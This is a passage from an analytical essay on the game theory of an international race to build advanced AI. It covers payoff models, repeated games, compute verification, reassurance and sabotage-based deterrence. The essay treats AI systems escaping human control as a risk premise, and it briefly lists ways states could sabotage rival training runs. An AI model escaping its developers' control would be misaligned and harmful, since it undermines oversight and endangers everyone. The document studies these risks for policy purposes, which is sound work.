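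The value of losing does not appear in the formula, because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of coming second. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, however strong it is. It does matter when A is unsure whether B is building. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. If the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, A should hold back as long as it puts the chance that B is building below about 56 per cent. At a risk of 12 per cent, just above the crossover, that threshold falls to about 19 per cent.

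The right-hand column is less encouraging because if B builds, A gains $(1-p)(W-L)/2$ by building too, which is positive unless doom is certain. The term $pD$ appears in both cells because in this model the risk is the same whether one state builds or both do.

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND reach the same pair of results by a different route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops it either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to limiting risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to $x$, which is less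 than a half. As soon as either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the danger. With $W$ and $L$ for the payoffs of coming first and second, a country that accelerates gains

$$g = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(W - L)$$

in expected prize. If $g$ is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as the stag hunt.

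They say that incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers. But they put no figures on $g$ or $c$, so the prisoner's dilemma in their title is one of two possible games. Since $x$ cannot be negative, $g$ cannot exceed half the difference between coming first and coming second. A government that put $c$, the expected harm from an accelerated race, above that amount would be in the coordination game however much speed it could gain by cutting corners. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer $c$ anyway and can only affect who comes first.

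### Why a worse disaster may not deter

David Tan, a finance scholar, draws the bleakest conclusion from this reasoning. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats the launch of AGI as an investment that a player can make now or put off. Theories of investment usually recommend waiting when the outlook is uncertain and mistakes are expensive. Tan argues that this advice fails when a mistake ruins everybody. If the winner takes the whole prize, the state that deploys first can expect

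$$(1-p)W - p|D| - I,$$

where $I$ is the cost of the investment, and the state that comes second can expect $-p|D|$. It gets none of the prize and suffers the same ruin. To choose between leading and following, a state compares the two, and $p|D|$ drops out. Leading is better whenever $(1-p)W$ exceeds $I$, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Deployment is worthwhile only if the first payoff is above 0, which means $(1-p)W$ must exceed $I + p|D|$. In what Tan calls the suicide region, the prize is large enough to make states race but too small to meet this condition, so they deploy although they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. With an investment of 1, a 15 per cent risk of disaster and a loss of 10 if it happens, states race for any prize worth more than about 1.2, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than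 about 2.9. If the loss is 20, the second figure rises to about 4.7 and the first stays the same, so the region widens but states still race for the same prizes.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, according to Tan, because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Its payoff for waiting is roughly 0, so the harm from a nuclear war counts fully against striking. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for general readers that uses the example of a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but states will if the prize goes to one of them and the explosion hits them all.

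Inside the suicide region, however, a state that knew its rival would not deploy would not want to deploy either, because its expected payoff from deploying would be below 0. If the investment cost is left out, the region begins where $p$ exceeds $W/(W+|D|)$. The game in this region is therefore the stag hunt described above, with mutual deployment as its bad equilibrium. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. That premise, rather than the algebra, rules out a mutual stop. Tan infers that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, however, they could work with the same payoffs if each side had good enough evidence that the other had stopped. Tan concedes something similar when discussing verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping its word.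 A leader that could confirm that its rival was far from deployment would have time to put safety first, though a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

The premise does fit the test case, where B is building. But $|D|$ cancels there only if A's decision doesn't affect the danger. In Tan's own formula, safety is $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which rises with the time $\tau$ that a developer spends on safety research before launch. If A's withdrawal let B take longer, B's launch would be safer than the hurried launch A would have made, and $|D|$ would no longer cancel.

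It can also count in the other direction. Tan considers a state that believes its own precautions are better than its rival's, and shows that this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading:

$$|D|\,(p_{\text{rival}} - p_{\text{self}}).$$

If a disaster costs 10, and the risk of causing one is 20 per cent for the rival and 10 per cent for the state itself, the premium is 1, equal to the whole investment in the example above. The more such a state fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, so a limited accident that frightened everybody could speed up the race. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as people who have justified building AI in this way. If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, and its true premium is negative.

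Tan proposes two complementary remedies. Under the first, private liability, a developer would deposit a large sum before launch and forfeit it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. To eliminate the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still narrow the region. The second remedy is to share the prize. With the figures used above and a loss of 10 from the disaster, a promise to give the loser 37.5 per cent of the benefits would delay deployment until it was worth the risk to both states together. But Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, and a state that expects to be dominated has little reason to trust a promise that only the winner could keep.

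### How much danger would a second builder add?

In all three of these models, a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change, and say that changing it would alter the game. It is easy to see how. Let the shared cost be $c$ if one country accelerates and $c + k$ if both do, so that $k$ is the extra danger that the second one brings. A still gains $g$ in expected prize by accelerating. If B holds back, A should accelerate when $g$ exceeds $c$. If B accelerates, A should accelerate when $g$ exceeds $k$. Which game the two countries are in depends on these two comparisons alone:

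| | $c$ less than $g$ | $c$ more than $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ less than $g$ | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |
| $k$ more than $g$ | chicken | harmony |

If $k$ is zero, only the top row is possible, and there A should always build if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. They say it would require caution to make a country more likely to come first, and would also require either that second place be better than first or that acceleration do good on balance. If $k$ can be positive, chicken can arise without any of these conditions.

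In the test case, a government should ask how much its own entry would add to the danger. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, that doom is 9 times as bad as losing, and that a country which keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a one in four chance of coming first. Then $g$ is half the value of winning, and A should hold back if its entry would raise the risk of doom by more than about 5.6 percentage points. That could happen if A's presence made B hurry, or if a second system could also escape control. If A would be a much more careful builder than B, its entry might instead lower the risk, which is Tan's saviour premium.

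### Pausing without leaving the race

In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and their co-authors, whose paper on superintelligence the first section introduced, a second racer does add danger. A state either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale. That makes 15 per cent a reasonable guess, but the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more doesn't measure the risk itself.

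A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth $1 - v$, where $v$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 if second place is as good as first to 1 if the loser gets nothing. Catastrophe costs both states $C$, which may be larger than 1. The leader is ahead in capability by $\Delta$, and $\sigma$ stands for technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

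A state that pauses while its rival races falls back by 0.15, the difference between the two safety levels. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add to one, so one of them always builds it. $\sigma$ therefore measures how much luck affects which state does.

Take equal rivals, $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If B pauses and A pauses too, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If A races instead, it wins 82 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff is about $0.695 - 0.123C$. Pausing is better once $C$ exceeds about 1.6. Now let B race. If A races too, it can expect $0.425 - 0.15C$. If A pauses, it still wins 18 per cent of the time, and can expect about $0.182 - 0.123C$. Pausing is better only once $C$ exceeds about 8.9. In general, if $q$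 is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, $s$ is the safety level of a racer and $b = (1-s)/\sigma$, a state should pause against a pausing rival when

$$C > \frac{v}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-b}\right)q - 1,$$

and against a racing one when

$$C > \frac{sv}{1-s}\left(e^{b} - 1\right)q - 1.$$

A lead changes $q$, and with it all the thresholds. The figures below are the values of $C$ above which each state does better to pause, again with $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$:

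| Leader's advantage | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. For equal rivals, a mutual race is the only equilibrium when $C$ is below 1.6, a world they call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both equilibria. They call this world Trust, and it is another stag hunt. Above 8.9, in the world called Safe Harmony, both states pause.

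A lead of 0.1 makes Safe Harmony easier to reach. Once $C$ passes 4.3, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. A laggard that can work this out should pause too, because its own threshold is only 2.8 when the leader pauses.

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and neither would gain by switching. With these settings it appears only when the lead is greater than about 0.13, and at a lead of 0.2 it occurs for values of $C$ from 1.4 to 3.6. A state in this model can therefore rationally hold back while its rival keeps building, and the cost of catastrophe this requires is one that many governments might accept as realistic.

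But the leader in this example has not given up much. Complete safety lowers its capability by 0.15, and its lead is 0.2, so it can take every precaution and still be slightly ahead. It wins 62 per cent of the time. A "pause" in this model is a slower, fully safe form of development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as a policy whose main aim is to get AGI sooner than anyone else. The pausing leader is not racing by that definition, although it is still developing AI.

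The difference matters most between equals. When B races, A's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because A sometimes still wins, and does so safely. If pausing took A out of the contest, B would always win, the risk would stay at 15 per cent, and A would do better to race at any value of $C$. A real stop also changes the other threshold. If a mutual pause meant that nobody built superintelligence and both states got 0, equal rivals would prefer it to racing alone only once $C$ exceeded about 5.7, rather than 1.6. This follows from the crossover formula, since $1/(1+5.7)$ is about 15 per cent.

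So the model supports the claim that a state with a comfortable lead can use that lead to work on safety, but it doesn't support a halt by one state. The same idea appears in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, where the leader's safety grows with its lead. Both give much weaker support for restraint by a state that is level with its rival or behind.

### How large is the winner's advantage?

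The thresholds fall quickly as the loser keeps more of the value of winning. With equal rivals and $\sigma = 0.1$, pausing against a racing rival is best once $C$ exceeds 8.9 if the loser gets nothing, 5.9 if it keeps 30 per cent of that value, and about 1 if it keeps 80 per cent. More luck in the race also lowers the threshold, because a rival then gains less by cutting corners. If the loser gets nothing but $\sigma$ is 0.2, the threshold is about 2.2.

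People who urge the United States to race usually assume that the winner would gain close to the largest possible advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument. They argue that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project could finish. Such a sudden leap would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to overpower every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country, which would threaten the democracy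 that the race was supposed to defend.

If this is right, raising $W$ in the crossover formula also changes the other terms, because whatever makes the prize large also makes doom more likely and more severe, and adds a risk of war. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt, and that states would need only imperfect verification to avoid racing. (Their payoff table appears to have two entries swapped, since as printed it makes restraint best whatever the rival does.) They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument shows that the risk is higher if the world is as racers describe it, which is a good reply to someone who stresses the prize and ignores the danger. But someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could accept every step and still want to race.

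A trust dilemma does not help A either once B is building. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one with equally bad results if the United States does not. A state that cares above all about its survival will then build, but it would hold back if the second figure were 5 per cent. In the test case, the chance of an equally bad result from B's system is much higher than 20 per cent, unless A thinks that B will fail, or that B will keep control of its system and not use it to dominate A.

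Their account does suggest that coming second may be less hopeless than $v = 1$ implies. A state that falls behind, even by choosing to hold back, may still be able to steal the leader's models or threaten its data centres, and none of the tables include these moves. Using them could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, but a leader that knows its rival has them cannot count on taking everything.

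### What each side believes

The models also depend on what a mutual stop is worth, about which their authors make quite different assumptions. In the crossover formula it is worth 0. For Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives even if both countries keep to the baseline pace, and somebody collects the prize without paying $c$. If a mutual stop is worth $r$, the crossover becomes

$$p > \frac{W - r}{W + |D|}.$$

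If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, valuing a stop at half as much as winning lowers the crossover from 10 to 5 per cent. States might value a stop that highly if they expected to build the same systems safely a decade later. A government that thought it was falling behind its rival in every other field, and saw AI as its only way to catch up, might instead count a stop as a loss half as large as the gain from winning. Its crossover would then be 15 per cent.

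Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the dangers and rewards alike. Suppose instead that, for both countries, doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but A puts the risk of doom at 20 per cent and B puts it at 1 per cent. A is then in a stag hunt, while B is in a prisoner's dilemma. B will build whatever A does. If A knows this and thinks its own entry adds no danger, it will build too. Both will stop only if each government puts the risk above the crossover and believes the other does too.

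Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards ranking loss of control above defeat by a rival. They point to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. Most of this evidence shows that researchers and voters are worried, not that any government ranks the dangers in that order. As an example of official concern, they also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on AI safety, which his successor revoked in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, the team concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect racing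 to bring more benefits than drawbacks.

A may also be mistaken about what B is doing. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China puts more effort into spreading existing AI through its economy. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a mistake would not change A's best move. In a stag hunt, if A builds because it wrongly believes B is racing, it gives B a good reason to start racing.

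## Can restraint last when each side can respond to the other?

In the previous section's models, each side chooses only once. Real governments can watch each other and change course. If state A holds back this year, it can resume next year, and a rival that breaks an understanding has to expect a response.

Game theorists study this question by having the players repeat the same game. Suppose two states repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. In each round, each state receives 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one builds, it receives 4 and the other receives 1. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower for a state that is impatient or thinks the game may soon end.

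Suppose each state holds back as long as the other does, but builds for ever once the other has built. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A state that keeps holding back gets 3 in every round. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that. If $T$ is the payoff for building alone, $R$ the payoff for mutual restraint and $P$ the payoff for a mutual race, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

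$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{4-3}{4-2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, holding back forever is worth 15 and cheating is worth 12. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states that each expect the other to always build still have no reason to stop.

In the test case B is already building, so A would have to make the first move. Suppose A holds back for one round as an offer, and goes back to building if B doesn't join in. A loses 1 in that round, because it gets 1 instead of 2. If B accepts, A gains 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 in total when $\delta$ is 0.8. The offer is therefore worth making if A thinks there is at least a one in four chance that B will accept. Restraint is much easier to defend as a trial than as a permanent stop.

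Slow detection weakens the threat of a response. If a state can cheat for $n$ rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes $\delta^n \ge 1/2$. With $\delta = 0.8$, restraint can last with a delay of three rounds but not four.

Restraint is weaker still when one state can win the race for good, since a permanent winner has no response to fear. Suppose that building for one round while the other state holds back brings a chance $w$ of a victory that pays 4 in every round afterwards. With $\delta = 0.8$, cheating is worth $12 + 8w$, which exceeds the 15 from continued restraint once $w$ is above 37.5 per cent. If both states knew in advance which round would decide the race, neither would hold back in that round. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

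### Pacing along a safety threshold

In a repeated game, only the players' memory changes from round to round. In AI development, capability and knowledge about how to control it also accumulate. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

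A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate $\alpha$, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate $\beta$. Firms discount future profits at a rate $r$. Two firms that start level on the threshold can pace, which means developing at speed $g$ and never running any risk, or they can race. Measured in years of present profit, the two plans are worth

$$\text{pacing} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing} = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda},$$

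where $\lambda$ is the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth what it is actually worth.

If we treat the unit of time in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples as ten years, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, and its rival's lowers them by 10 per cent. The discount rate is 30 per cent, the threshold moves at half of full speed, and the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year. Pacing is worth $1/(0.30 - 0.05)$, or 4.0 years of present profit, and racing is worth $1/(0.30 - 0.10 + 0.09)$, or about 3.4. If the hazard were only 3 per cent, racing would be worth about 4.3, more than pacing.

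Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plan is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | below 5% a year | only racing |
| between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | racing and pacing |
| above $(1-g)\alpha$ | above 10% a year | only pacing |

The lower cutoff applies when both firms follow the same plan. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace, so a risk of more than 5 per cent outweighs the extra growth from racing. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm slows to half speed, it gives up 10 points of its own growth, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of more than 10 per cent. It can avoid the risk only while the firm is ahead, because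 the danger depends on the more capable of the two firms.

The middle region is a stag hunt played out over time, in which the leader gains from restraint only if its rival joins in. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and has just reached the threshold. It slows to half speed, and the rival catches up after two years. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's plan is worth about 3.70 years of profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader starts racing again, the plan is worth 3.40. Racing from the beginning would have been worth 3.45. Since a failed attempt loses the leader only 0.05 years of profit, it should slow down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join in.

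Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent above the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium if the threshold moves at less than a tenth of full speed, and pacing is the only one if it moves at more than 55 per cent of full speed. A greater danger also favours pacing. So does patience, if the danger grows as capability moves further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the later, riskier years of a race. But if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance from the threshold, even very fast safety progress doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both firms race.

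The timing of a pause also matters. Existing systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so it brings safety only once the threshold has caught up with them. In the example with a constant hazard, two evenly matched firms do better to pause if the threshold would catch up in less than about 15 months, and to keep racing if it would take longer. Firms that wait for clearer proof of danger can therefore wait until pausing is no longer the better choice.

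Everything so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. AI companies often have more advanced systems in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A cheat can then build up a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. With the example's figures and a constant hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is less than about six years. By then a cheat would be three years ahead. If growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven months. Openness matters only between the two cutoffs, because pacing fails below the lower one however open the firms are and lasts above the upper one however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on what they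 are developing internally.

The players in the model are companies that want profit. The paper notes in a footnote that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but it doesn't work out that case. A government that cares about the lives lost in a disaster, and not only about lost income, would find pacing easier to sustain. But restraint would be harder for a government that expects the leader to disarm or dominate it. The model doesn't capture that kind of loss, because a firm that falls behind keeps earning money forever, at a somewhat lower rate, and no firm ever wins outright.

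Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how much depends on being able to resume. In it, a firm that stops can never start again. If its rival learns of the stop only after a long delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection eventually helps, but it can do harm first, because a firm that will quickly find out when its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news. If both wait, neither stops. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in ruin.

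### Waiting, and trading technology for restraint

Some of the danger comes from deploying a technology before anyone understands it. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gain knowledge at random intervals and decide in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the contest lowers it by $e$, which is less than 1, so both would rather lose than share a disaster.

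When $e$ is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and no disaster happens. A state loses little by waiting because, in the model, its knowledge grows just as fast when it has deployed nothing. The model therefore supports holding back a finished system, but it provides little evidence about stopping research.

In this model, safety research can increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example, losing is 30 per cent as bad as disaster and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if they later draw level they use only a safer version. If safety research brings the risk below 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Large enough safety improvements do reduce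 it. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real states could do worse.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If the states are bitter enemies, a laggard with a fair chance of winning will cut corners on safety because it doesn't expect to win safely. If it catches up, it has less reason to do so, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. This is a problem for the grim trigger, because A's restraint deters B only if A would start building again if B did. If A has fallen some way behind by then, it may build recklessly.

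A leader might instead offer the laggard a deal to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard gives up its own research. If either breaks the deal, both race. Otherwise it lasts until the leader reaches transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that ends the contest.

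When the prize is large and each ordinary advance is moderately useful, the deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard thinks it can win and prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather share nothing. Making a loss less harmful eliminates the deal altogether in this example, because the leader then has less to fear from a race.

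Sharing technology can sustain a deal for restraint where cash payments fail. A laggard that takes cash and does no research falls further behind every year, so the leader has less and less reason to pay. The laggard can foresee that the payments will stop, so it would start racing before then. The leader expects this and never starts paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. For some parameter values, the deal survives even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research in secret, because such research is costly and an accident would reveal it.

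Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge evidence that such help has made some recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Their bargain also gives only the laggard a reason to hold back. The leader keeps building, with less pressure to hurry, and the laggard must accept losing the race. If A worries that B's system will escape control, such a deal reduces the danger but leaves most of it under B's control.

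### What each side would have to detect, and how soon

Restraint can last only if a state can detect cheating, decide how to respond and restart its own programme before its rival could gain a lasting advantage. Training a frontier system takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so most verification proposals involve tracking these chips and the data centres that house them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that chips in declared data centres do nothing forbidden, that newly made chips go to declared data centres, and that nobody has a hidden stock of older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the methods for declared sites are technically sufficient. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can watch a site, instruments can measure its power use and network traffic, and auditors can rerun part of the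 declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the site off.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

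Hidden chips are the weak point in verifying restraint. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has located data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably identify a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones begin to look like any other building.

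A small site is slow as well as hard to find. In an invented example, a training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years on 10,000 chips of the same kind. Inspectors might miss a site of that size at first, but they would have a long time to discover it through a whistleblower or an electricity bill. Technical progress shortens that time, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a large run among several innocent-looking data centres, and that better algorithms let the same chips do more. It concludes that inspections may have to cover even sites with a few hundred chips.

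Inspectors could borrow some methods from nuclear agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a data centre against its design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no secret rooms. Records from companies that supply data-centre equipment other than AI chips could also point to undeclared sites. But if training ever worked well on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would not detect it.

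Koopmanschap and Barten ask only what is technically possible, and many of these methods require a government to let foreign inspectors in. In the test case there is no agreement, so A must rely on satellites, spies and public records. These can show that B is building an enormous data centre, but much less about what runs inside it.

If B can't tell that A has stopped, A's restraint can't change what B does. A can still open its own data centres to inspection without waiting for B. In the previous section's model, better information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but nobody can respond to what they learn. Stafford and Trager point out that in a longer contest the same information lets states punish cheating, which makes agreements possible.

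### Reassurance

B may be building mainly because it fears what A would do with a lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could calm such fears. By restraint they mean a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than slower development. Their main aim is to keep frightened rivals from starting a war, though they note that fear could also make rivals develop AI more recklessly. In the test case, B would have to make this promise, and the more A trusted it, the less A would lose by coming second.

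Patell and Guest take seriously the objection that a state planning to dominate others would make the same promise. If a government spent a great deal of money to prove its good faith, an aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from not being attacked before it is ready. Damage to its reputation might deter it today, but would matter less once it no longer needed other countries. Leaders also change, and a successor may want something different.

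Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on how the state later behaves. The United States might place assets in escrow, for example, and lose them if it broke its commitment. But AI could make a country so rich that losing any deposit it could afford today might not deter it. A state could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and a rival would need proof that the state had no secret systems without them, which brings back the problem of hidden chips.

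One reply is that complete trust may not be necessary. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it to destroy others. The rival may also expect to catch up later. A government with all these doubts needs much less reassurance to keep it from going to war. The reply is weaker when applied to stopping AI development, since a government can keep building AI as insurance against a danger it considers unlikely.

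### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might let one country dominate the rest or might escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

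A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then tamper with the training data or make chips fail, and later openly attack the cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this form of deterrence already exists because such attacks are easy enough and data centres are exposed enough. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

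If they are right, A can stop building and still keep B from winning by threatening to sabotage B's project. In the repeated game at the start of this section, B gets 4 a round for building alone and 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose a wrecked project leaves B with 1. B then does better on average by holding back if sabotage has more than a one in three chance of success. To make this threat, A needs good spies and the means to attack, but not a frontier system of its own.

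The threat works only if B believes it, and B has good reasons to doubt it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one. If A strikes early, it may start a war over a harmless commercial project, but if it waits until it is sure, B may already have what it wanted. B could also spread its training over many sites, so A would have to find and disable all of them. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely states are to attack for such reasons, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

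Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to make the standoff safer. States would tell each other in advance which steps lead to which response, keep data centres away from cities, improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday services. These measures would make a mistake less likely, but they require rivals to agree on what counts as dangerous and to allow inspections, much of what a treaty would have required. If B has nuclear weapons and doubts that A would risk a war over a training run, it may keep building, and A will have to decide whether to carry out its threat.

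## Could the builders of the atomic and hydrogen bombs have held back?

In the models of the last two sections, a state's best move depends mostly on what its rival is doing and how much it would lose by finishing second. American leaders had to judge both when they decided to build the atomic bomb in 1941 and the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Historians now know a good deal about what the rivals were doing, so they can check how far the situation forced those decisions.

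### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was working in New York, wanted to keep any evidence of such a reaction from German scientists. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was about to look for the new neutrons, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing.

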